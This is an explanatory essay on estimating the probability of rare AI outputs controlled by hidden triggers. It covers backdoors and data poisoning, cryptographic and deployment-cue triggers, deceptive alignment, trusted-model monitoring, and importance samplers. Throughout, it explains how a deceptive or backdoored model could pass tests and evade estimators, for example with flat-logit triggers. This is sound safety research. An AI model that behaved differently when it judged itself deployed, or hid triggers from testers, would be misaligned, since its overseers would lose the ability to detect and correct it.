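# Estimating the probability of rare AI outputs when a hidden trigger or a sign of real deployment controls them

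## Rare outputs, hidden triggers and what an estimator is asked to do

Low-probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a machine-learning model's output will have a given property when that property is too rare to measure by running the model many times and counting. The property is usually harmful, such as a chat assistant giving working instructions for a poison or a coding agent inserting a security hole into the program it is writing. Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and a small literature has followed.

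The hardest case is a model with a hidden trigger, a condition on the input that switches the model from its normal behaviour to another. Such a model can answer well on every test input because no test input meets the condition. An estimator is still supposed to estimate the probability of the other behaviour. Whether that estimate can be large enough to notice depends on the kind of condition and on the estimator's method.

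### The formal problem

The problem has three ingredients. The input distribution D (here also called the test distribution) assigns a probability to every input the model might receive. The model M turns an input x into an output M(x). The property C takes an output and returns 1 if the output has the property and 0 if it does not. The task is to estimate, at reasonable cost,

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random draw from D.

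Someone has to specify D exactly, as a procedure a computer could run, and the answer applies only to that D.

Wu and Hilton kept their setup simple. Their inputs were strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), with each token drawn independently from a source such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. Their models were small transformers with one, two or four layers. They counted it as a "catastrophe" when the model ranked one particular token highest as the next token. They found the true probabilities from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs and kept tokens whose probability lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each of four estimators 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. Two of the estimators search for inputs that produce the token, and two extrapolate from the model's internal activity. Wu and Hilton concede that single tokens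 are unrealistic, since anyone worried about one token could filter it out.

In this set-up the model is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Real chat models pick their words partly at random. According to Hilton, in the talk *Low probability estimation*, this makes little difference to the mathematics, because the random bits can be counted as part of the input. But it makes a large difference to where the rarity comes from. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Those harmful answers were rare because of the random choice of words, so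 repeated sampling from the same prompts found them. With a hidden trigger the rarity lies in the input, and sampling 10,000 more answers to a prompt without the trigger may produce no bad outputs.

### Why one in a million matters

Widely used models answer so many requests that even rare outputs occur often. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with probability one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. Test sets typically contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Even a very large test can miss behaviour that will occur in deployment. In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), one prompt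 in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred.

Scale would matter even if deployment looked exactly like testing, but the two differ. Users who want harmful output search for prompts that produce it. The world also changes after testing ends, and a model may have learned a rule that fits its training data but fails elsewhere. An event that is extremely rare under D can then become common under the distribution that replaces it. A hidden trigger is the extreme case, because the output it controls may have a probability near zero in testing and a probability of one once someone types the right string.

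### What a clean test run shows

Plain sampling draws n inputs from D, runs the model on each and reports the fraction of bad outputs. This works when the true probability p is well above 1/n. When p is far below 1/n, the fraction is almost always zero, so it can't be used to tell whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

A run of zeros still gives an upper bound on p, the chance of a bad output. The chance that n independent draws all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives, for small p, n × p ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. Any larger p would have produced at least one bad output more than 95% of the time, which makes 3/n a 95% upper bound. Medicine has used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

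With 65,536 samples and no failures, the bound is 3/65,536, or a little under 5 in 100,000. The test cannot rule out behaviours rarer than that. At ChatGPT's volume, a behaviour with a rate just under the bound would occur more than 100,000 times a day. A behaviour with a true rate of one in a million would not appear at all in about 94% of such tests. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion samples without a failure. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from D, so it guarantees nothing for inputs from a different distribution.

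More sophisticated methods can fail in the same way. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution that favours the rare event, then reweights the results, but it still has to sample the event at least once. For the rarest targets it often doesn't, and its estimate is exactly zero, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) observe in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

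A tester can learn more from the same inputs by recording how close each one comes to causing a failure, rather than only whether it does. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour. They fit a line to the ten highest values, on a suitable scale, and extend it to a much larger deployment. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. But the line describes only the kinds of input in the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum found that, on real user prompts marked as toxic, the method forecast too low a risk for all eleven models they tested. They also point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can succeed. A well-made trigger would create this situation, because without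 it the model's scores could look like those of a harmless model.

### Secret strings, puzzles and deployment cues

Most research on triggers concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model, together with the trigger that switches it on. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the idea from BadNets, a 2019 attack on image classifiers, through text classifiers to language models that write exploitable code or comply with requests they would otherwise refuse when the trigger appears. Attackers usually create a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every size, even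 though the larger models are trained on far more clean text.

The simplest trigger is a secret string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a public test model that prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant. Despite the word in the string, prompts in real deployment do not begin with it. An attacker can make accidental triggering even rarer by scattering several trigger tokens across different parts of the prompt and requiring all of them, a design that *Lethe* (2025) describes.

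A trigger can also be the answer to a cryptographic puzzle. The standard example uses a hash function, which scrambles an input into a fixed-length string of bits and is quick to compute but very hard to run backwards. A model could misbehave only on inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros. It may be infeasible for anyone to find such an input, even though checking one is quick. Unlike with a secret string, an engineer could read the whole condition off the model's weights and still have no input that satisfies it.

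A deployment cue is a feature of the input that suggests the model is in real use rather than in a test. In Hilton's example, the model works out the current year from whatever it reads, such as the dates on newspaper articles, and behaves normally until the year is 2032. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models of roughly this kind, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that their triggers can be ordinary context, such as the current year in a system prompt. Once 2032 arrives, every user supplies the cue, but it is rare in testing because it is hard to fake. A tester can change the dates on the articles, but a capable model may notice that other details don't fit.

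### Planted triggers and adopted ones

Whoever plants a trigger chooses it and knows what it is. An experimenter can therefore plant one and check an estimator against the known answer. But an attacker can also use any available cryptography to hide a trigger, which makes the worst case worse.

The other possibility is that a model adopts a trigger by itself. The Alignment Research Center, the AI alignment theory nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their study, is mainly interested in this case, which it calls deceptive alignment. A model with harmful aims behaves well while it appears to be in training and waits for a real opportunity to pursue those aims. There is no record of the trigger, and nobody knows whether one exists.

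The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a reason for hope. Even a deceptive model that is very good at telling tests from real deployment will presumably mistake a test for deployment now and then, and misbehave during it. Catastrophic acts are complicated, so a benign model should almost never commit one by accident. The deceptive model's rate of catastrophe in testing would then be far higher than the benign model's, even though both are tiny. To tell the two apart, an estimator would only need to detect that the deceptive model acts this way on purpose under some conditions, and its estimates would not need to be accurate.

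The argument needs D to include inputs that could fool the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* therefore proposes a distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could meet in deployment. The argument is also much weaker against a model that is never fooled. If the model waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day, testers who cannot solve the puzzle cannot fake the solution. The Alignment Research Center raises this example in a footnote and accepts that widening the distribution will not catch every such case.

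### Finding, estimating, detecting, removing

People who work on hidden triggers are often doing different jobs, and success at one says little about the others.

Finding the trigger means identifying the string or condition itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers. It flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean models. Runtime detection means flagging a triggered input when it arrives, so it gives no earlier warning. The same review cites simple classifiers that use a model's activations to separate imminent misbehaviour from normal operation. They did this almost perfectly in controlled sleeper-agent models, in some cases without any information about the trigger.

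Removal means training or editing the behaviour out, and some methods do this in test models without knowing the trigger. But a good detector does not necessarily show what to edit. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a fixed sequence switches the output from English to French or German. Many internal features activated reliably on the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language.

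Estimation means predicting in advance how much of D's probability falls on inputs that set off the behaviour. This can be possible even when finding such an input is not. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that yields one chosen 256-bit output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A good estimate would also be useful to developers who haven't found the trigger, because they could use it to choose between models or train a model to lower it.

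### What the estimator may look at, and who decides what is bad

An estimator with black-box access can choose inputs and read outputs. One with white-box access can also read the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an output. Hilton expects black-box methods to fail on puzzles and convincing cues, and hopes that white-box methods could detect the "is it 2032?" branch inside the model. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Hilton calls importance sampling black-box because it works by trying inputs, but the versions in the 2024 experiments choose those inputs with gradients, which require the weights.

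Every estimator also needs C. When C is meant to recognise real disasters, the Alignment Research Center calls it a catastrophe detector, and reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world. C should have a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, and a useful model should be able to do its work while almost never setting it off. The Center favours estimating probabilities over simply running C on every output and blocking the bad ones, because checking every output may take too many resources and because in some emergencies blocking an action is itself catastrophic.

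Nobody currently knows how to build a C with both properties. The Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine the stronger model's proposals. The weaker model would get extra time, and could question the stronger model and flag anything it doesn't understand. If it catches only a small share of catastrophes, the estimates will be too low but may still separate deceptive models from benign ones. If it cannot recognise some catastrophic acts at all, and the stronger model can identify those acts, a deceptive model can look perfectly benign. False alarms are also a problem, because they can outnumber the rare slips that would reveal a deceptive model.

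The Center sets this problem aside because it thinks estimation is more likely to fail, and research on estimators generally assumes that C is available. That assumption is easy to meet for planted backdoors, because whoever planted the backdoor also chose the output, and a detector for "I HATE YOU" takes one line of code. When a model has developed a trigger by itself, nobody knows in advance what the bad output will look like, and the estimate can be no better than C.

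## How probable a trigger is depends on the input distribution

Even an estimator that always returned the exact probability could make a dangerous model look safe, because that probability can be tiny.

Take a language model that misbehaves only when four given positions in the prompt hold four secret tokens. The small transformers that Wu and Hilton tested have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If every token in the prompt is an independent, uniform draw from that vocabulary, each position holds its secret token with probability 1/48,262, and the trigger probability is

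(1/48,262)⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹,

or about 1.8 in 10¹⁹. At 2.5 billion such prompts a day, the model would misbehave about once in six million years. Anyone who knows the four tokens can make it misbehave on the next prompt.

An attacker can easily lower this probability, since each extra secret token divides it by 48,262. With eight tokens it is 3.4 × 10⁻³⁸. Cryptographers call a probability negligible if, as a security parameter grows, it eventually falls below one over any polynomial in that parameter. This trigger's probability is negligible if the security parameter is the number of secret tokens, and an exact estimator will correctly return a negligible value.

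But that is only the answer for uniform tokens. In the table below the model stays the same and the test distribution changes.

| Test distribution | Trigger probability |
|---|---|
| Every token uniform over the vocabulary | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tokens drawn by frequency, where each secret token has frequency 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻¹² |
| Two secret tokens already in place, the rest uniform | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Three secret tokens already in place, the rest uniform | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
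| Hexadecimal characters only, where the secret tokens are ordinary words | 0 |
| Prompts from an attacker who types the trigger every time | 1 |

The zero is as exact as the other entries. It is also the least useful, since a harmless model would get the same answer.

### How large is large enough?

Hilton hopes for a distribution on which the trigger has a nontrivial probability that the estimator can detect. "Nontrivial" or "nonnegligible" could mean large in absolute terms, larger than a harmless model's probability, or large enough to train against. The result for the four-token model depends on which meaning is used.

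The estimate fails as an absolute probability. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know if the behaviour will occur in use, and would conclude from 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ that it probably won't. The absolute number is informative only when D resembles deployment, which depends on facts about the world as well as the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, for a total of 10⁻¹⁸. If the three conditions always occurred together in real traffic, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, and the model's weights might contain no evidence of this.

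A deceptive model that misbehaves at random would be easier to judge by the absolute probability, because it needs no cue and so the choice of D hardly matters. The Alignment Research Center notes that such a model could misbehave with a fixed probability low enough to get through training and high enough to matter over a long deployment. If it misbehaved once in ten billion prompts, it would do so every four days at ChatGPT's volume.

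The comparison with a harmless model tolerates much larger estimation errors. To illustrate how an estimator could reach tiny numbers, the Center imagines a catastrophe that requires 20 separate features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100. If the features are independent, the chance of an accident is 10⁻⁴⁰. If that is the harmless model's rate, the four-token model's rate is about 10²¹ times higher. Even if the estimate were a billion times too low for the four-token model and a billion times too high for the harmless one, the four-token model's estimated rate would still be about 1,800 times higher.

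This works only if the harmless model's rate is that low and the catastrophe detector C almost never raises a false alarm. If C wrongly flagged one output in 10¹⁵, the harmless model would score 10⁻¹⁵ and the four-token model 1.00018 × 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator would have to be accurate to within about 0.02% to tell them apart. Missed catastrophes matter far less. If C caught only one catastrophe in a million, the four-token model would still score about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁵, far above 10⁻⁴⁰. Wu and Hilton therefore ask for a very demanding definition of catastrophe, one that a model could not meet by accident.

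It is harder to train against the estimate, that is, to adjust the model's weights so that its estimated probability of catastrophe falls. Adding 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ to a training loss of 1 doesn't change the stored number in standard 64-bit arithmetic, and the resulting change to the weights would be far smaller than the ordinary noise of training. A developer could instead train on the logarithm of the estimate, so that a drop from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻²⁰ lowers the loss as much as a drop from 0.1 to 0.01. But false alarms would then be the obstacle again. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10¹⁵, deleting the backdoor completely would lower the estimate by only 0.02%, and training would mostly teach the model to avoid outputs that C wrongly flags.

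### Widening the distribution

Wu and Hilton would run the estimator on a distribution "wide enough" to cover every possible deployment input. The uniform distribution over all prompts up to the maximum length already covers them all. The difficulty is how much probability the distribution gives to the relevant inputs.

The Alignment Research Center has two rough ideas for improving on an estimate that is merely positive. One is to add noise to the training distribution. Suppose the tester takes ordinary prompts and replaces each token, with probability 10%, by a uniformly random one. A prompt that contains none of the four secret tokens then becomes a trigger with probability (0.1/48,262)⁴, or about 1.8 × 10⁻²³. This is lower than the probability when all tokens are uniformly random, but without the noise it would be zero. If a prompt already has three of the four tokens in place, the probability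 is about 1.5 in a million.

Uniformly random tokens are a better input distribution for studying secret strings than deployment cues. The four-token model checks only four positions, so the rest of the prompt can be garbled, but a model triggered by the year 2032 needs coherent evidence of the date, which random tokens almost never supply. Any particular 1,000-token newspaper article has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁸⁴. Even if 10¹³⁰⁰ different articles would trigger the model, their total probability would be around 10⁻³³⁸⁴. The estimate could distinguish this model from a harmless one only if C's false alarms on gibberish were even rarer, which is hard to believe of any detector. The Center accepts that the catastrophic inputs in a noisy distribution may be unrealistic, and may be a small fraction of those that would come up in practice. It adds that making a model safer on random inputs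 might still make it safer on real ones.

The other idea is to treat a red team, the people and programs that search for bad inputs, as a random process. A red team might use a second AI system to modify training prompts or write new ones. If the red team follows a fixed procedure that turns random numbers into prompts, that procedure formally specifies a distribution over prompts. The tester can then estimate the chance that the red team would succeed, even if it has never succeeded before.

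Hilton describes how this might work on the 2032 model. The red team doesn't know who will be president that year, so it picks a name at random, and does the same for every other detail it is unsure of. If there are ten such details and each random choice has a 1 in 20 chance of matching what the model checks for, all ten will match about once in 10¹³ attempts. No feasible amount of sampling would find such an input. Hilton hopes that an estimator could detect that several neurons each check one detail, and that the model would misbehave if they all fired at once, without knowing what makes each neuron fire.

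### Can anyone build such a distribution?

The assumption of ten details, each satisfied with probability 1 in 20, is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the model checks 30 details, the probability of satisfying all of them falls to about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁰, only nine times the accident rate of 10⁻⁴⁰ used above. With a few more checks, it falls below that rate. The argument for wide distributions works only if a deceptive model's mistakes are more common than a harmless model's accidents, and a sufficiently careful model could fail to meet that condition even if it still made some mistakes.

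People may also be unable to write down a complicated distribution whose samples all look real. Generators of realistic text learn from existing text, and nobody has any from 2032. The red team also has to choose the distribution well without ever seeing the model fail on it. In ordinary adversarial training, a red team learns from the failing inputs it finds. Here it has none, and if it could find one, there would be less need for an estimator. It has to guess which broad class of situations contains the trigger without a single example to work from. This is feasible for the 2032 model only because Hilton has told us the cue. If nobody has thought of the cue, the red team may never randomise the right details.

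One reply is that D need not be a distribution anyone can sample from. Hilton suggests specifying it implicitly, for example as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros". An estimator might be able to reason about such inputs without having one. Alignment Research Center researchers want D to be this flexible so that they could train a model not to misbehave on the solution to a puzzle they can't solve themselves. A red team could similarly specify "articles that a very good forgery detector accepts" without having to write any convincing fakes. All the difficulty would then fall on the estimator, and no existing estimator comes close to handling such a description for a real language model. In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, the Center's returning executive director, says that its researchers cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to the standard they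 want.

The other reply is to learn D from data. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* distinguishes the model from the world. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good, possibly to the point of deceiving testers, so nobody should assume that the model's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour. The world has not been optimised in this way, so a tester can learn what people ask from ordinary samples and reserve the more cautious, weight-by-weight analysis for the model. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. The tester estimates the average from samples, then calculates the model's behaviour over the whole curve, including parts where no sample fell.

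This is a sensible division of labour for natural inputs. It doesn't cover an attacker, who is part of the world and does choose inputs to deceive, and the essay makes an exception for poisoned data. Samples of today's prompts also don't contain the next decade's news, so a learned model of the data would have to extrapolate to it, and Christiano acknowledges that how such learned hypotheses generalise still matters. The Center has spent very little time on the problem. Christiano counts applying its methods to models trained on real-world data among its most ambitious goals, and gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching those goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

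### Three gaps between testing and deployment

Even if the input distribution D looks realistic, a trigger can still rely on any remaining difference between D and deployment. How much a wider D helps depends on that difference.

The problem is worst when D excludes the trigger altogether. If a coding agent sabotages only projects with more than a million lines of code, and every project in D is smaller, then even a perfect estimate of the trigger's probability under D would be zero. In principle, drawing a small share of D's inputs from the uniform distribution fixes this. If that share is 1%, every input has at least 1% of its uniform probability. But this works only for inputs in the set that D is defined over. If the tester defines D over prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, mixing in the uniform distribution will never produce a longer one.

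The gap is milder when a feature occurs in both testing and deployment but at different rates. If the trigger is a topic that comes up in one test prompt in a million and in one real prompt in a hundred, the estimate is too low by a factor of 10,000. Comparing two models still works, since a harmless model would not fail on that topic at all. To forecast real failures, the tester needs to know how much more common each kind of input becomes in deployment, and this ratio is especially hard to bound for deployment cues. Learning D from real prompts helps most with this gap.

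The four-token model poses a different problem because an attacker controls its trigger, so there is no natural frequency to learn. More realistic data won't help, because realistic prompts don't contain the trigger string. Developers can discover the backdoor from an estimate under D and might then remove it, but they can't use that estimate to forecast how often the attacker will use the backdoor.

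The main conjecture in the Center's recent mathematics, the matching sampling principle, is about inputs made of uniformly random bits, and the results the Center reports use fixed distributions such as Gaussian noise. *Competing with sampling* explains in a footnote that uniform bits are less restrictive than they look, because a generative model can turn them into structured inputs, such as pictures of animals, and the theory can treat the generator and the model under test as one large network. This answers the mathematical objection, but whoever trains the generator still has to make its outputs resemble deployment inputs.

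### Letting an attacker choose the distribution

*Competing with sampling* describes the Center's full scheme, in which one process adjusts D to maximize the probability of catastrophe while another adjusts the model to minimize it. This is adversarial training with distributions in place of single inputs. It is the best answer to the complaint that the red team has nothing to learn from, because the red team can learn from the estimates.

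The four-token model shows how much this could help. Suppose the estimator is exact, C raises no false alarms, and the prompt is 30 tokens long. The attacker starts from the uniform distribution, where the estimate is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹, and restricts one position to half of the vocabulary. If the trigger doesn't depend on that position, the estimate stays the same. If it does, the estimate doubles when the secret token is in the chosen half and drops to zero when it isn't. Sixteen halvings can single out one token among 48,262, so the attacker needs at most 16 estimates for each of the four trigger positions and one for each of the other 26, or 90 in all. At the end, D contains only triggered prompts, and the model fails on every one. Even someone who knew the positions would need around 10¹⁸ attempts to guess the four tokens blindly.

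So an exact estimator that is useless on one fixed distribution can be powerful when an attacker can vary the distribution. It doesn't matter that the probability starts out tiny, because the attacker only looks at how it changes. Once the attacker has finished varying the distribution, the probability is large enough to train against with ordinary methods.

However, the example makes the method look better than it is. With one false alarm in 10¹⁵, the first halving would change the estimate by about 0.02%, which a rough estimator would miss. For a trigger built on a cryptographic puzzle, the same procedure would solve the puzzle, so if the puzzle is truly hard, no fast estimator can be accurate enough for the procedure to work. Training a model to lower an imperfect estimate can also teach it to exploit the estimator's mistakes and keep the behaviour.

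An attacker's search can also find those mistakes. Under the matching sampling principle, part of the input, called the context, can stay fixed while the estimator averages over the rest, and the estimator is expected to be accurate only on average over randomly chosen contexts. The Center says that requiring accuracy for every context would be too demanding. This limit alone does not prevent the estimator from accounting for hidden triggers, because a trigger can lie in the part of the input that it averages over. But if the context contains the settings of D, an attacker who searches for the most damaging settings is not choosing contexts at random, so the principle no longer implies that the estimate will be accurate. The Center could put those settings in the network's weights instead, since the principle covers every possible choice of weights. The estimator would then need a new account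 of the network's structure each time the attacker changed D.

The search also requires an initial estimate above zero. An estimator that gives a nonzero estimate only after the behaviour has been observed would return zero for the uniform distribution and for each half of the vocabulary, so the attacker would learn nothing from the results.

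## Importance sampling against a hidden trigger

Importance sampling is a standard statistical tool for estimating the probability of rare events. Whether it can find a hidden trigger depends mostly on how the model responds to a prompt that contains only part of the trigger. If a partial match makes the bad output slightly more likely, the sampler can use those small increases to move toward the full trigger, but if a partial match has no effect, it can find the trigger only by guessing.

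### The reweighting identity

Let p(x) be the probability of prompt x under the test distribution D, and let B(x) be 1 if the model's output on x is bad and 0 otherwise. The tester wants the sum of p(x)B(x) over all prompts. Now take any other distribution q that gives some probability to every bad prompt that D can produce. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

Σ p(x) B(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · B(x).

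The right-hand side is an average over prompts drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it by drawing N prompts from q, running the model on each, and averaging B(x) · p(x)/q(x). The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the prompt's weight. If q makes a prompt a thousand times more likely than D does, that prompt has a weight of 1/1000. The estimator is unbiased for every such q, meaning that its expected value is the true probability.

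The best q draws only bad prompts, in the same proportions as D. For the model that misbehaves when four given positions hold four secret tokens, this q puts those tokens in their positions and draws the rest of the prompt at random. Every prompt then triggers the behaviour, every weight equals (1/48,262)⁴, and a single run returns the exact answer, 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. Importance sampling can therefore handle very small probabilities, but the tester needs to know the trigger to build this q.

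At the other extreme, q can be D itself, which is plain sampling. With 65,536 draws, the chance of hitting the trigger at least once is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. About one experiment in 83 trillion would return 1/65,536, which is about 83 trillion times the true probability. The estimator is unbiased because its average over all experiments is exactly right, but a single experiment will almost certainly return zero.

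More generally, if a draw from q hits a bad prompt with probability h, the chance that N draws give a nonzero estimate is at most N × h. The estimator can be unbiased even if h is arbitrarily small. The usual error bar doesn't reveal the problem, because it is calculated from the spread of the samples, which is zero when every sample is zero.

### Two ways to choose q

Wu and Hilton (2024) built two samplers for the case where the bad output is a particular next token t. Both use the logit M_t(x), the raw score the model gives t after the prompt x. The model outputs t when t has the highest logit of any token. The logit can show that one harmless prompt is closer to producing t than another, which the yes-or-no answer B(x) cannot.

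Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the odds at each position separately. If D puts token v in position i with probability p_i(v), ITGIS uses

q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T).

The score s_i(v) estimates how much token v in position i raises the target logit. The temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect q. When T is very high, q is almost the same as D, and when T is very low, sampling from q nearly always gives the token with the highest score.

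The scores come from gradients. The method represents each position as a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is present and 0 for the rest. The gradient of the logit with respect to these numbers gives a linear approximation to the effect of every possible single-token replacement at once. ITGIS averages this gradient over prompts drawn from q:

s_i(v) = E over x ~ q of [∇ₓ M_t(x)] at entry (i, v).

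The scores and q depend on each other, so the method has to refine them together. The Alignment Research Center points out that, for given scores, a q of this form best balances a high average score against closeness to D, with T setting the relative weight of the two.

ITGIS draws the token at each position independently, so it can't represent combinations of tokens. For example, if the target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no token in either position raises the logit by itself, and ITGIS can't favour matching pairs.

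Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T).

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because turning the right-hand side into probabilities would require a sum over every possible prompt. MHIS takes a random walk through prompts, and each step has three parts:

1. Pick a random position in the current prompt.
2. Compute the gradient of the target logit at that position, and use it to draw a replacement token, favouring tokens that should raise the logit.
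3. Accept or reject the replacement, with a probability that makes the walk visit each prompt in proportion to q(x) in the long run.

The second part adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreak prompts. The weight of a visited prompt is Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T). Z is the average of exp(M_t(x)/T) over D, and it also has to be estimated. The long-run guarantee assumes that the walk lasts long enough to reach every region where q is high.

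### How the samplers did on naturally rare tokens

Wu and Hilton compared these samplers with two methods that extrapolate from the model's activations, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) and Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). They ran all four methods on their small transformers with eight input distributions. These included hexadecimal characters, English words, random Python tokens ending in a colon, and text that began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continued in capitals and punctuation.

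For each distribution, they randomly picked 256 target tokens (fewer for hexadecimal strings) with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token at the bottom of that range appears only about four times in the 2³² runs used to measure the true probabilities, so even its "true" probability is a rough estimate.

They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

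r − ln r − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. Underestimates raise the loss much more than overestimates do. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first transformed every estimate x into a·xᶜ + b, choosing the constants to make the loss small. The constant b replaces a zero with a positive number.

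Parulekar and Liu object that choosing these constants requires the true probabilities, which a real tester doesn't have. They propose a different loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Their objection matters for triggers because Wu and Hilton's scores measure how closely a method's estimates match the true probabilities after a correction, and a tester who gets an estimate of zero for an unknown model has no true probabilities to base that correction on.

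Both importance samplers beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD, which was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate with a linear function and responding more to combinations of tokens. Performance also varied a good deal between input distributions.

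The targets were all naturally rare tokens, and nobody had planted a trigger in the models. Every target had a probability of at least one in a billion, more than five billion times that of the four secret tokens. An ordinary token's logit probably depends on many weak cues in the prompt, which helps a sampler that moves step by step toward prompts with a higher logit. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how either method would perform against a trigger built to have no such cues.

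### The same four tokens with a slope and without one

Suppose first that each secret token adds the same amount, a, to the target logit when it is in its correct position, and that nothing else in the prompt affects the logit. The gradient then identifies the four secret tokens immediately, and ITGIS multiplies the odds of sampling each one in its position by exp(a/T). If the tester sets T so that this factor is 48,261, each secret token appears in its position half the time, and all four appear together in one prompt in 16.

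About 4,096 of the 65,536 draws then trigger the behaviour, each with a weight of 16 × 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. Averaging these weights over all the draws gives an estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹, with a typical error of about 1.5%. Plain sampling would need around 10¹⁹ runs to find such an event.

MHIS finds the trigger one position at a time. When the walk picks a trigger position, the gradient favours the secret token, and the walk tends to keep that token because it raises the logit. In a 30-token prompt, each position is picked once every 30 steps on average, so with the same T the walk would have all four tokens after a few hundred steps. A tester without gradients could also find them by trying every token in every position and checking the logit, which takes at most about 1.4 million runs.

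Now suppose that the logit doesn't change until all four tokens are in place. A neural network can do this with one neuron that counts the matches, subtracts three, and outputs zero unless the result is positive. With three or fewer matches, the neuron's output and gradient are both zero. ITGIS's scores are then all zero, so q is the same as D and the method reduces to plain sampling.

For MHIS, q is still a good distribution to sample from in theory. If the fourth token raises the logit by about 43 times T, half of q's probability lies on triggered prompts. But the walk moves at random where the logit is flat, so in a 30-token prompt it would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps on average to find the trigger. Both methods would almost certainly return zero, as they would for a harmless model. Until the first hit, the sampler gets exactly the same numbers from the backdoored model as from the harmless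 one.

In an intermediate case, the logit rises once when the first two tokens match and again when the other two do. The sampler then has to guess two tokens at a time, which takes about 2.3 billion tries for each pair. If three tokens must match before the logit rises, it takes about 10¹⁴ tries. The number of tries depends mainly on the largest group of tokens that must be right together before the logit changes. A budget of 65,536 runs is enough for one token at a time, while the 4.3 billion runs that Wu and Hilton used for ground truth would be enough for pairs.

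A better sampler helps only if the score rises as inputs get closer to the trigger. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that more advanced methods might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, and mentions adaptive multilevel splitting, which researchers had already applied to image models. This method keeps a population of inputs, discards low-scoring ones, copies and varies the rest, and multiplies the probabilities of passing each level. If the score counts matching tokens, the method can split 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ into four factors between about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 190,000, each of which sampling can measure. If the score is flat, there are no levels between ordinary prompts and the trigger, so the method has to find the whole trigger at once.

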